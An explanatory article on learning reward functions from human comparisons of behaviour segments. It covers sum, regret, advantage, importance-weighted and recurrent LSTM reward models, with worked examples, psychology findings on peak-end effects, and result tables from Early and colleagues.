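# Reward models that weight timesteps and use history, learned from comparisons of behaviour segments

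## Learning a reward from comparisons of short segments

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot, by letting it act and rewarding what it does well. Someone usually has to write the reward function, but for many tasks nobody knows how. For example, a person can recognise well-scrambled eggs without being able to score them from a robot's sensor readings. Preference-based reinforcement learning instead learns the reward from comparisons. People watch two short clips of the agent's behaviour and pick the better one, a program fits a reward function to many such choices, and the agent trains on the fitted reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that this works with deep neural networks. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips using 900 comparisons, collected in under an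 hour.

Each comparison gives one judgment about whole clips, but the agent needs a reward at every step. The standard approach is to treat a clip's value as the sum of the rewards at its steps. Other reward models let a step's reward depend on earlier or later steps, or give some steps more weight than others.

At each step the agent takes an *action* based on the current *state*, which describes the environment at that moment. For a robot, the state is typically its joint angles and velocities. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, and a *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory, usually shown to the labeller as a clip. The agent tries to maximise its *discounted return*, the sum of future rewards with a reward $k$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$,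 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

Agents usually gather new experience as they learn, but in *offline reinforcement learning* the policy is learned from a fixed dataset of earlier trajectories. This makes sense where exploring with an untrained policy is costly or dangerous, as Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*. However, the data contain no evidence about actions nobody tried, and a naive algorithm will readily overrate them. Work on reward models often uses the offline setting anyway, because a fixed dataset removes exploration as a factor.

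### The sum model and its loss

Write $\hat r(s,a)$ for the fitted reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The segment score is the plain sum over the segment's $H$ steps:

$$R(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \hat r(s_t, a_t)$$

The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 rule for ranking things from paired comparisons, then turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a person prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^0$:

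$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)} + e^{R(\sigma^0)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^0))}}$$

Fitting means choosing $\hat r$, in practice the weights of a neural network, to minimise the cross-entropy between these predictions and the labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \big[\, y \log p + (1-y) \log (1-p) \,\big]$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers $\sigma^1$, and the sum runs over all labelled pairs. The label $y$ is 1 if the person chose $\sigma^1$, 0 if they chose $\sigma^0$, and 0.5 for a tie.

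Suppose a walking robot plods steadily through segment A, while in segment B it strides out briskly and then stumbles. The current reward model gives these values:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Segment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Segment B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −1.7 | 1.0 |

The scores differ by 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. This pair adds $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss if the person chooses A, and 1.31 if they choose B.

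After a choice of A, the loss pushes the reward of every step in A up and the reward of every step in B down, all equally strongly (0.27, the probability the model had given to the wrong answer). The stumble and the three good strides before it therefore get the same adjustment. The model can learn to reward them differently only from other comparisons, in which brisk strides appear without a stumble.

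Among other practical fixes, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, since people make mistakes even on easy pairs. This changes the 0.73 above to 0.71 and keeps every prediction between 0.05 and 0.95, so a single mistaken label cannot produce a very large loss.

### Two assumptions that can fail separately

The sum model rests on two assumptions, which *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) lists separately. The first is that the reward is *Markovian*, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. The second is that every step counts equally towards the judgement of the segment. People often reject both together, as Kim and colleagues do with their Preference Transformer network, but either assumption can be false while the other is true.

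*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) includes a small navigation task in which the Markovian assumption fails. The agent moves around a plane, the state contains only its position, and time spent in the treasure zone earns a reward only if the agent has already passed through the key zone. The true reward for a position in the treasure zone therefore depends on the path the agent took to get there. A Markovian reward model has to give that position a single value, somewhere between the two true ones, so a policy trained on it gains little by visiting the key zone first. Weighting timesteps equally still works in this task, because the rewards for steps in the treasure zone add up once the agent has the key.

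Early and colleagues measured how much accuracy a reward model loses by ignoring history, using total returns from a known reward function as labels instead of comparisons. A model that summed memoryless per-step rewards predicted the returns of unseen trajectories with a mean squared error of 7.8. Recurrent networks, which carry information forward from step to step, had errors below 0.5.

Whether a reward is Markovian depends on what the state includes. The treasure reward becomes Markovian again if the state includes one more bit for "has the key". This is called *state augmentation*. Christiano and colleagues did something similar in their Atari experiments, where the reward model took the preceding four observations as input. But someone has to know which part of the history to add.

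A fall is a different kind of case in which equal weighting can fail. Kim and colleagues instructed labellers to give lower priority to a hopping robot that lands unsteadily, even if it has travelled further than the robot it is compared with. The sum model can often handle this, because a fall is visible in the current state and can carry a large negative reward.

The sum model stops working when a fall changes how much the other steps matter. If two robots stay upright and take identical final steps, but one first takes three good strides (worth 1 each) and the other three poor ones (worth 0.2 each), their scores differ by 2.4. The model then predicts that people choose the better walker 92% of the time. If both robots instead fall in the same way in the final step, the fall subtracts the same amount from each score, so the difference is still 2.4 and the prediction is still 92%. But a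 labeller who sees both robots fall may hardly care which one walked better beforehand.

No penalty for falling, however large, can fix this, because the penalty cancels out, but an *importance weight* can. If the presence of a fall cuts the weight of the other steps to a tenth, the difference shrinks to 0.24 and the prediction to 56%. Every reward in this example depends only on the current state and action, so the Markovian assumption still holds.

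The agent's return discounts later rewards, but the segment score weights all timesteps equally. Christiano and colleagues interpret this equal weighting as assuming that the labeller doesn't care when things happen within the clip. They thought explicit discounting would also have been reasonable.

### Credit within a segment

*Within-segment credit assignment* means working out how much each step contributed to the judgement of the whole segment. The labels do not fully determine these contributions. In the worked example, if segment B's reward were 0.25 at every step, its score would still be 1.0, and the prediction of 0.73 and the loss would not change, but the reward would no longer reflect the stumble. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) centres its criticism of the field on the fact that training constrains a segment's total reward, but policy optimisation then uses the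 values of individual steps.

Without further information, credit can be spread evenly across the steps of a trajectory. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) estimate the quality of each whole trajectory from the comparisons, then give every step an equal share, reasoning that nobody can know beforehand which steps were responsible. They fit the reward for each region of states by averaging the shares of the steps that fall in it over many trajectories, so a region that appears mostly in good trajectories gets a high reward. This can work, but it relies on the regions appearing in different combinations.

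That reliance is the main reason longer segments make credit assignment harder. Suppose a robot arm has to reach for a can and grip it. If some clips show only the reach and others only the grip, comparisons between them provide evidence about the reward for each. If every clip covers the whole task, the reach and the grip nearly always appear together, and the model can shift reward from one to the other without making its predictions worse. Clips in which the arm reaches and misses would show how to divide the reward, if the dataset has any. Longer segments also increase the number of values behind each label. A comparison of two four-step segments gives one choice that depends on eight step rewards, while a comparison of two 100-step segments, the length Kim and colleagues use (about three seconds of video), gives one choice that depends on 200.

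Longer segments also yield fewer comparisons for the same amount of viewing. *SP3O* (2026), which presents a method for training policies from segment preferences without a reward model, shows that a labeller who views $N$ steps in total can compare only $N/2L$ pairs of segments of length $L$. At 10,000 steps, the labeller can make 1,250 comparisons of four-step segments or 50 comparisons of 100-step segments.

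Raters compare segments because people can't judge single steps well. Christiano and colleagues found that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results from single frames, and that raters took a while to work out what was happening in very short clips. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. They settled on clips of one to two seconds, roughly the shortest length at which raters spent most of their time watching the clip rather than working out the situation. The extra steps give raters the context they need, but also make it harder to tell which steps led to their preference.

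### Recovering credit and training a policy

Two questions about any of these reward models need separate answers: whether the model identifies the steps that decided a comparison, and whether its reward trains a good policy. There are results showing that a model can do either without the other.

Christiano and colleagues ran some of their robotics experiments with a *scripted teacher*, a program that labels comparisons using a known reward function instead of a person's judgement. With 1,400 such labels, agents trained on the learned reward did slightly better than agents trained on the true one. They tentatively suggested that the learned reward also credits behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. This misidentifies which steps earned the true reward, but it seems to have made the task easier to learn.

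Early and colleagues observed the opposite failure when they gave some agents the true reward at every step but only the ordinary state, without the hidden information (such as possession of the key) on which the reward depended. These agents performed poorly, even though no reward model could assign credit better than the true reward does. An agent that cannot tell whether it holds the key does not know whether to fetch it or head for the treasure.

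Predicting the labels well doesn't answer either question. On the key task, a recurrent network that produced no step rewards during training had the lowest error on total returns. When Early and colleagues extracted step rewards from it afterwards, their error was 0.010, barely better than the memoryless model's 0.011 and ten times their best network's.

Researchers mostly study the policy question on simulated robots. AntMaze and Gym-MuJoCo come from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of offline datasets that *Minari* (2026) describes as still the default benchmark for offline reinforcement learning.

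- In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal, with a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 everywhere else.
- In the Gym-MuJoCo tasks, simulated legged robots (Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah) have to move forward efficiently, and Hopper and Walker2d also have to avoid falling over.
- In the Robosuite tasks that Kim and colleagues use, a robot arm has to lift a cube or move a drinks can into a bin.
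- In Meta-World, a simulated arm has to carry out short tabletop jobs such as opening a drawer or pressing a button.

Results on AntMaze and Gym-MuJoCo are usually reported as normalised scores, where 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. These scores are calculated from the benchmark's own reward, regardless of what the labellers preferred.

Kim and colleagues train their policies with *implicit Q-learning* (IQL), an offline algorithm introduced by Kostrikov and colleagues. IQL estimates a value for each state without evaluating any action outside the dataset. It fits this value with a squared error that penalises underestimates more than overestimates, which pushes the value towards the upper end of what the recorded actions achieved. It then trains a policy to imitate the dataset's actions, giving more weight to those that do better than the value of their state.

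IQL updates its action values using the reward of one step plus the discounted value of the next state. Misplaced step rewards therefore enter these updates directly, even when the reward model's segment totals are correct. The harm depends on where the errors fall. Moving a reward from the grip to the reach changes little if every reach in the data ends in a grip, but if the arm can reach without gripping, it may learn to hover over the can.

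## How people judge a segment

A labeller's choice can differ from what a sum of step rewards would predict for three reasons. The recorded state may omit something the labeller can see, in which case the reward model needs a fuller state or access to history. The labeller may remember or attend to some moments more than others, which is the usual argument for importance weights. Or the labeller may be judging where the segment leads, in which case the score has to include how well things are likely to go from its final state.

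Missing state is the easiest of these to recognise. Kim and colleagues trained the Hopper robot to do two backflips in a single jump. A viewer can count the rotations, but the robot's joint angles and velocities can look the same halfway through the second flip as they did halfway through the first. The robot learned the double flip from 300 comparisons when the reward could use history, but failed to learn it with a Markovian reward. History only helps if the missing fact shows up in an earlier state. If the video shows a wet patch on the floor that no sensor records, somebody has to add it to the state.

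### Peaks, endings and duration

Kim and colleagues argue for importance weights partly from psychology, citing Daniel Kahneman for the claim that people are highly sensitive to remarkable moments.

The best-known experiment is in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* by Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993). They had 32 people hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other began with the same 60 seconds and continued for 30 more while the water warmed to 15°C, which still hurt, but less. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, 22 people picked the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the short trial and more.

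According to the *peak-end rule* in psychology, people judge a past episode mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. *Duration neglect* means that the episode's length matters very little. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) tested duration neglect in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*. Viewers rated their feelings while watching pleasant and unpleasant film clips of different lengths, then judged each clip as a whole. Length had a small effect on the overall judgements, and an even smaller one when people ranked the clips from memory.

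Suppose a labeller follows the peak-end rule and scores the segments of the two walking robots from the earlier example, averaging each segment's most intense reward and its last reward. The plodding robot gets 0.5. The robot that strides out and then stumbles gets −1.7, because the stumble is both its most intense reward and its last. The predicted preference for the plodder is then 90%, while the sum model predicts 73% regardless of when the stumble comes. If the stumble comes in the first step instead, the second robot's score is the average of −1.7 and 0.9, or −0.4, and the peak-end prediction drops to 71%.

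The effect is probably weaker in preference labelling. The people in the cold-water experiment felt the pain themselves and compared two episodes from memory, whereas a labeller watches a robot for a few seconds and may have both clips on the screen. Duration neglect in its original form can't arise when both segments have the same number of steps, but a labeller might still pay too little attention to how long a robot wobbles within a clip.

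Bewley and Lecue warn that people who judge videos rather than static plots may give more weight to the later and more intense parts. They therefore showed the two videos side by side, on a loop, with no time limit. Showing the clips together avoids the bias that comes from seeing one before the other. Looping lets people review the middle as often as the end, which Bewley and Lecue hoped would partly offset the peak-end effect. It probably helps more with endings than with peaks, because an intense moment such as a fall is still striking after several viewings.

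A direct test would show people the same events in different orders, or cut the same behaviour so that a stumble comes at the end of one clip and in the middle of another. Two 2026 studies draw on the peak-end rule but do not run this test.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) compared models using 876 corrections by 120 people, who watched a robot arm pick up and place objects and could interrupt it. In one model, the value of the robot's behaviour declines steadily until the person steps in. In another, inspired by the peak-end rule, the value rises to a peak and then drops. The steady-decline model predicted the time left before an intervention better, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.11 for the peak model, and was also better at inferring the goal the person had in mind. But these people acted while the robot was moving, so memory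 played little part, and the model's peak is the point of highest value, which need not be the most intense moment. The result is therefore evidence against one way of modelling interventions with the peak-end rule, but only weak evidence about how people compare two finished clips.

*PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for collecting players' ratings of how aroused they felt during recorded video games. The system predicts where a player's arousal changes abruptly, asks for ratings only around those points and interpolates the rest. In a study with 25 participants, this reduced mental workload without making the ratings worse. A few moments can therefore carry most of the information about how someone felt during a game. However, the system's design assumes the peak-end rule, and players rated their own feelings rather than judging which of two performances was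 better.

Some evidence about attention comes from an eye-tracking study cited by Kim and colleagues. People playing Atari games reacted more slowly and moved their eyes several times in states that could lead to a large reward or penalty. The players were deciding what to do next, though, not choosing between clips. Viewers probably notice a fall more than an ordinary stride, but there is only indirect evidence that they give the fall more weight than its reward already gives it.

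### Judging where a segment leads

People may judge a segment by what they expect to happen next, or by what nearly happened. For example, someone can dislike a clip of a car speeding towards a wall without seeing the crash. Bewley and Lecue consider this a more fundamental problem than the peak-end effect, because a sum over the recorded steps doesn't include events that were only expected or nearly happened.

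Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed a model in which people prefer the segment with less *regret*, meaning the one that gives up less compared with the best possible behaviour. Write $V^*(s)$ for the value of a state, which is the total future reward an agent can expect from there if it acts optimally. If actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, the regret of a segment with $H$ steps is

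$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_1) - \Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{H+1})\Big]$$

Here $s_{H+1}$ is the state in which the clip ends. The first term is the reward the agent could have obtained from the start of the clip. The bracket is the reward it collected during the clip plus the reward it can still get afterwards. The Bradley–Terry model uses the negative of this regret as the segment score.

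Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away, so its starting state is worth −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal and ends in a state worth −3. In the other it takes two steps away and ends in a state worth −7. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so the sum model predicts an even split. The regret is 0 in the first clip and 4 in the second, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people prefer the first.

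The formula has an equivalent form that also works when actions have uncertain results. The *optimal advantage* $A^*(s,a)$ is the expected loss from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, compared with acting optimally from the start. It is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. A segment's regret is the sum of these losses with the sign reversed:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = -\sum_{t=1}^{H} A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

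In this form, the model scores decisions regardless of luck, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the interface presents the question.

So the regret model is also an unweighted sum, with a Markovian term for each step. It is a rival explanation for much of what importance weights are meant to capture. Under this model, a fall gets a very low score because it greatly reduces the reward the robot can still earn, whether or not viewers pay it special attention.

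Weighting and regret give different predictions for the two robots that fall in the same way, one after good strides and the other after poor ones. Under the regret model, as under the sum model, the fall doesn't reduce the better walker's advantage. If labellers stop caring about the strides, only weighting, of the two explanations, can account for it.

Knox and colleagues tested their model on volunteers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The volunteers compared short clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The reward was 50 for reaching the destination and -50 for hitting a sheep. Each move subtracted 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The volunteers learned these rewards as dollar amounts and practised driving the van before each judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Removing people who had misunderstood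 the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 volunteers.

Since the rewards were known, the researchers could calculate both scores for every clip and had to fit only one number per model, the scale of the rewards. The cross-entropy loss on unseen choices was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for the sum model, against 0.69 for guessing. This means the typical probability given to people's actual choices was about 57% for regret, 54% for the sum model and 50% for guessing. Regret fits better, but both models leave most of the variation in people's choices unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, which supports the idea behind regret.

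Knox and colleagues then hid the true rewards, fitted a reward function under each model and computed the best policy for each function. With about 180 labels or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model's policy nearly always had a slightly higher return. With roughly 18 to 90 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the sum model. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the sum model's results. Without that batch, the sum model did worse than driving at random.

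This is good evidence that people look beyond the summed reward, but the set-up favoured looking ahead. The volunteers could see the map, knew what everything cost and had been told to maximise the van's earnings. Someone watching three seconds of a walking robot may have a much vaguer idea of optimal behaviour. But Knox and colleagues designed the grid so that the best route was hard to work out from most positions, and regret still fitted the volunteers' choices better than summed reward did.

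Regret also takes a lot of computation, because calculating it requires the optimal values under the reward function being learned, and these change whenever that function changes. Knox and colleagues avoided solving the task again each time by preparing a set of policies in advance and recording what each would encounter from every state. They then estimated a state's value from whichever policy did best under the current reward. This is manageable on a grid with a few known features, but much harder for a robot whose reward function is a neural network.

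### When the fitted reward is an advantage

Most programs fit human labels with the sum model, however people actually judge segments. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what happens if people judge by regret. Both models put a difference between two sums through a logistic function, so the fitting procedure is identical. It finds the number for each step that best explains the labels. If the labels follow regret, that number approximates the optimal advantage, even though the program treats it as a reward.

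Using the exact advantage as a reward preserves the optimal policy. The best action in every state earns 0 and all others earn less, so an agent maximises its total reward by always taking the best action. Training should become easier, because an action's immediate reward already includes its consequences. The discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. In fact, the agent needs no further training, since it can take the highest-scoring action in each state.

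This is one explanation for why the sum model works well in practice despite fitting people's choices poorly, though it can't explain every success. Christiano and colleagues also found that a learned reward could slightly outperform the true one, but their scripted teacher compared sums of true rewards, so its labels didn't depend on regret.

Trouble starts when the fitted advantage is wrong, and in particular when the best action in some state doesn't score 0. The labels do little to prevent this. If both clips have the same length, adding a constant to every step changes no prediction. For the robot that loses 1 per step until it reaches the goal, the true advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away:

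| Constant added | Step towards goal | Step away | One step each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | +1 |

A constant of 0.5 leaves the best policy unchanged, because going back and forth still loses reward. With a constant of 1.5, each round trip gains 1, so the agent earns more by going back and forth forever than by reaching its destination. Knox and colleagues show more generally that the damage depends on the highest total reward the agent can collect on a path that returns to its starting state.

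"Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward" concludes that treating the advantage as a reward does little harm once the error from a constant shift in the scores is under control, but that picking the highest-scoring action is simpler and better. A constant shift doesn't change which action scores highest. In offline reinforcement learning, however, this method may pick an untried action that the reward model overrates.

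The advantage argument also changes which step counts as deciding a comparison. Suppose a robot misplaces a foot and can no longer avoid falling. The fall has an advantage of 0, because no action could have prevented it by then. Only the misstep, perhaps half a second earlier, has a negative advantage. A reward model that gives its lowest score to the misstep may look wrong to someone who expects the lowest score at the fall, but it would penalize exactly the action the agent should avoid.

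### Human labels and scripted labels

Kim and colleagues compared their own labels with those of a scripted teacher, a program that always picks the segment with the larger sum of benchmark rewards. They report high rates of disagreement in all their tasks. In one AntMaze pair, the program picked the robot closer to the goal, but the human labeller picked the other because the closer one had flipped over. In a Walker2d pair, the program's label did not account for a fall.

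These disagreements show that scripted labels are a poor substitute for human ones. Policy scores also differ between the two kinds of label. Scripted labels also can't be used to test whether a richer preference model captures departures from a plain sum, because the program that produces them follows the sum model by construction.

But the disagreements don't show that people weight timesteps unequally. The labellers, Kim and colleagues themselves, followed written instructions that differ from the benchmark reward. In AntMaze, a robot that has fallen, hovers in place or moves away from the goal gets lower priority even if it is closer to the goal. In Walker2d, the same applies to a robot that slips or walks on one leg. A labeller who follows these rules will disagree with the benchmark even if they weight every timestep equally. The rule about moving away from the goal also resembles regret,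 since it concerns where the robot will end up.

The delivery experiment allows a cleaner comparison because Knox and colleagues taught the volunteers the same rewards they used to calculate the sums, so different instructions can't explain a mismatch. Confusion or inattention still could, but random errors wouldn't explain why people favoured clips that improved the van's prospects.

### Whether to keep or correct a bias

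If importance weights help a model predict choices because people overrate peaks and endings, an agent shouldn't necessarily act on those weights. Knox and colleagues distinguish the model that describes how people judge from the model one would want people to follow because their labels would then be most informative.

The case for correction is strongest for endings. Kim and colleagues drew their segments at random from longer recordings, so a stumble in the last frame of one clip could just as well have been in the middle of another. If labellers penalise the stumble more when it ends the clip, they are responding to where the video was cut, which has nothing to do with the task. An agent trained on that extra weight would learn something false about what people want. This could hurt people, as in the cold-water experiment, where a system that followed the majority's choice would give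 them 30 more seconds of pain.

The argument for keeping unequal weights is that they are a bias only if some other weighting is correct, and nobody has shown that the value of a robot's behaviour is the plain sum of its steps. Someone who rejects a robot that walked well but fell once may just care a lot about falls. Correcting that judgement would overrule the person whose preferences the method is supposed to learn. Even in the cold-water experiment, one could argue that people who choose the longer trial get a better memory in return and are entitled to value it.

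A reward model can also use importance weights to explain the labels and then leave them out of the rewards that train the policy, as Preference Transformer does. This corrects a bias if the weights reflect a quirk of how the labeller watched the segment, but if they reflect a real priority, the policy may lose part of what the labeller wanted. The two cases can't be distinguished from the labels alone, because both lead to the same choices.

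Changing how people see the clips could help to separate the effects of viewing conditions from what people care about. If extra weight on the ending disappears when people replay the clips or see them cut differently, it probably came from the viewing conditions. If a fall still dominates their judgement after several viewings from different starting points, it is more likely to be something they care about, and the safer default is to keep the weight on it. This check is only possible while people are still available to label clips. With an old dataset, whoever trains the policy has to decide which weights to trust without it.

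## Recurrent reward models that carry a hidden state

When the recorded state omits something that a labeller saw earlier in the clip, a reward model may be able to infer it from the preceding steps. Early and colleagues do this with recurrent networks, which carry a set of numbers, called the *hidden state*, from step to step and update it along the way. In the key-and-treasure task, the network has no built-in information about the key. It has to learn to change its hidden state when the agent passes through the key zone, and to give treasure a higher reward afterwards.

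Write $h_t$ for the hidden state after step $t$. The return $G$ of a trajectory $\xi$ with $T$ steps is then

$$G(\xi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, a_t, h_t), \qquad h_t = \delta(h_{t-1}, s_t, a_t)$$

The function $\delta$ updates the hidden state, which starts each trajectory at a fixed value $h_0$. In the key task, $h_0$ is 0, $\delta$ changes the hidden state to 1 when the agent enters the key zone and keeps it at 1 afterwards, and $R$ equals $h_t$ at every step in the treasure zone. Without $h_t$, the formula is the ordinary sum of Markovian rewards. A reward model must learn $R$, $\delta$ and $h_0$ together from the totals alone.

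The hidden state can represent a fact about the world or something in the labeller's mind. Early and colleagues' examples include a gymnastics judge who can tell when one manoeuvre ends and the next begins, the owner of an assistant robot whose mood depends on how the day has gone, and a holidaymaker whose star rating follows the peak-end rule. The equations are the same for all three, so we can't tell from a good fit whether the hidden state represents a missing fact or a bias.

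The hidden state can depend on what happens, but it must not affect what happens next. The key meets this condition because it changes only the reward for the treasure. The formula doesn't cover a key that also opens a door, because that key would change where the agent could go. The formula also leaves out anything that can't be inferred from the recorded states and actions, such as the wet patch on the floor.

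Later theory relaxes some of these conditions. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) covers the case where the learner sees the hidden state only through noisy observations. The learner must estimate how likely each possible hidden state is, and the accuracy of the learned reward depends on those estimates as well as on the preference data. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, motivated by neuroscience evidence that internal states affect how people respond to what they see. Its results don't require the hidden state to follow a Markovian update rule like $\delta$.

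### Labels on bags, rewards inside them

Learning step rewards from returns is a case of *multiple instance learning*, in which labels apply to groups of items rather than to single items. For example, a pathologist may label a tissue slide as cancerous without marking which patches contain the tumour. The slide is a *bag* and the patches are its *instances*. The learner sees only the bags' labels, but may have to predict the instances' labels too.

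Early and colleagues model a trajectory as a bag and its steps as instances. The return is the bag's label, and the step rewards are the missing instance labels. The simplest multiple instance learning methods treat a bag as an unordered set of independent instances, so they won't work for the key task, where the order of the visits matters.

Other methods handle dependent instances with transformers or graph networks. Early and colleagues preferred the *long short-term memory network* (LSTM), a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it stores, discards and passes on. Like the return formula, an LSTM has an explicit hidden state and a rule for updating it, so one can inspect that state or give it to an agent. *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward* also treats sequences as bags, but uses a transformer that attends to both earlier and later steps.

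### Four networks

Early and colleagues compared four networks. Each converts a step's state and action into features and ends in a *head* that outputs a prediction. The networks differ in what the head receives and what its output means.

The *memoryless network* is the baseline. Its head takes the features of a single step and outputs that step's reward. The predicted return is the sum of these rewards.

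The *embedding-space LSTM* comes from earlier work on multiple instance learning. It reads the whole trajectory and passes only the last hidden state to the head, which outputs the return. This gives no step rewards, so Early and colleagues extract them after training. They feed the head the hidden state from every step, treat its outputs as running totals $\hat g_t$, and take the differences:

$$\hat r_t = \hat g_t - \hat g_{t-1}, \qquad \hat g_0 = 0$$

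These differences always add up to the predicted return, however wrong the running totals are along the way. Suppose an agent picks up the key, walks to the treasure and spends two steps there:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Running total from the head | 3 | −1 | 4 | 2 | |
| Extracted reward | 3 | −4 | 5 | −2 | 2 |

The predicted return is exactly right, so the loss is zero, but every step reward is wrong. Training corrects only the final total, not the earlier totals.

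The *instance-space LSTM* uses nearly the same parts, but its head outputs a reward for each step, and the network sums these to get the return. The loss is now computed from the step rewards, so training adjusts them directly. The rewards in the table could still fit one trajectory, but the same head must also produce rewards that sum to the right return for thousands of others.

Even so, the individual step rewards can be wrong even when their sum is correct. For example, a network could count the treasure in its hidden state and assign all the reward to the final step. Training the step rewards directly makes sensible ones more likely, but the loss doesn't rule out wrong ones.

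In both LSTMs, the head receives only the hidden state, which must therefore hold the agent's current position as well as its history. The *skip-connection LSTM* also sends the current step's features directly to the head, so the hidden state only has to store the history. It is otherwise the same as the instance-space LSTM.

### Five tasks with something missing from the state

Four of the tasks take place in a small square, where the agent can move in four directions or stay put, with some random drift. Episodes last 100 steps, and the state contains only the agent's position.

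- In Timer, the treasure zone costs the agent 1 per step for the first 50 steps and pays 1 per step after that.
- In Moving, the treasure zone slides left and right at a constant speed.
- Key is the key-and-treasure task.
- In Charger, each step in a charging zone adds 0.02 to a charge level, up to a maximum of 1, and each step in the treasure zone pays the current charge level.
- In the modified Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land on a pad, spend 50 steps there, then take off and hover. Episodes last up to 500 steps, and the state includes position, speed, angle and leg contact but not the time spent on the pad.

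The missing information depends only on the time in Timer and Moving, but on what the agent has done in the other three tasks.

For each task in the square, Early and colleagues generated trajectories from random actions and kept 5,000, limiting how many could have the same kind of outcome. In Key, for example, the agent could fail to find the key in no more than a quarter of them. Random actions would rarely land a spacecraft, so the 9,762 Lunar Lander trajectories came from agents trained on the true reward. Both procedures made the data more informative, but they relied on knowledge of the task that someone learning an unknown reward wouldn't have.

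### Getting the total right and getting the steps right

The first table gives each network's mean squared error in predicting the returns of unseen trajectories. Early and colleagues divided the Lunar Lander rewards by 100, so the errors on that task aren't comparable with the others.

| Return error | Memoryless | Embedding-space LSTM | Instance-space LSTM | Skip-connection LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
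| Timer | 130.8 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 0.6 |
| Moving | 22.2 | 13.0 | 11.1 | 5.3 |
| Key | 7.8 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Charger | 7.8 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Lunar Lander | 2.3 | 0.42 | 1.22 | 0.50 |

All the LSTMs beat the memoryless network on every task. The second table compares their step rewards with the true ones:

| Step-reward error | Memoryless | Embedding-space LSTM | Instance-space LSTM | Skip-connection LSTM |
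|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 0.217 | 101.8 | 0.263 | 0.073 |
| Moving | 0.068 | 3.033 | 0.069 | 0.026 |
| Key | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Charger | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Lunar Lander (×10⁻⁵) | 7.5 | 120.2 | 9.3 | 7.4 |

The embedding-space LSTM has the lowest return error on Key and Lunar Lander, but its step rewards are usually very inaccurate because its running totals are uncorrected. On Timer, the step rewards are typically off by about 10, although the true reward is never larger than 1.

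Training the step rewards directly removes these huge errors, but doesn't always do better than ignoring history. On Timer, Moving and Lunar Lander, the instance-space LSTM predicts returns much better than the memoryless network, but its step rewards are no more accurate. Adding the skip connection brings the LSTM's step error about 60% to 96% below the memoryless network's on the four tasks in the square.

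Some of that gain may come from how small the hidden states were. Early and colleagues gave every LSTM a hidden state of just two numbers. Without a skip connection, those two numbers have to encode the agent's position as well as its history. A larger hidden state might have been able to encode both.

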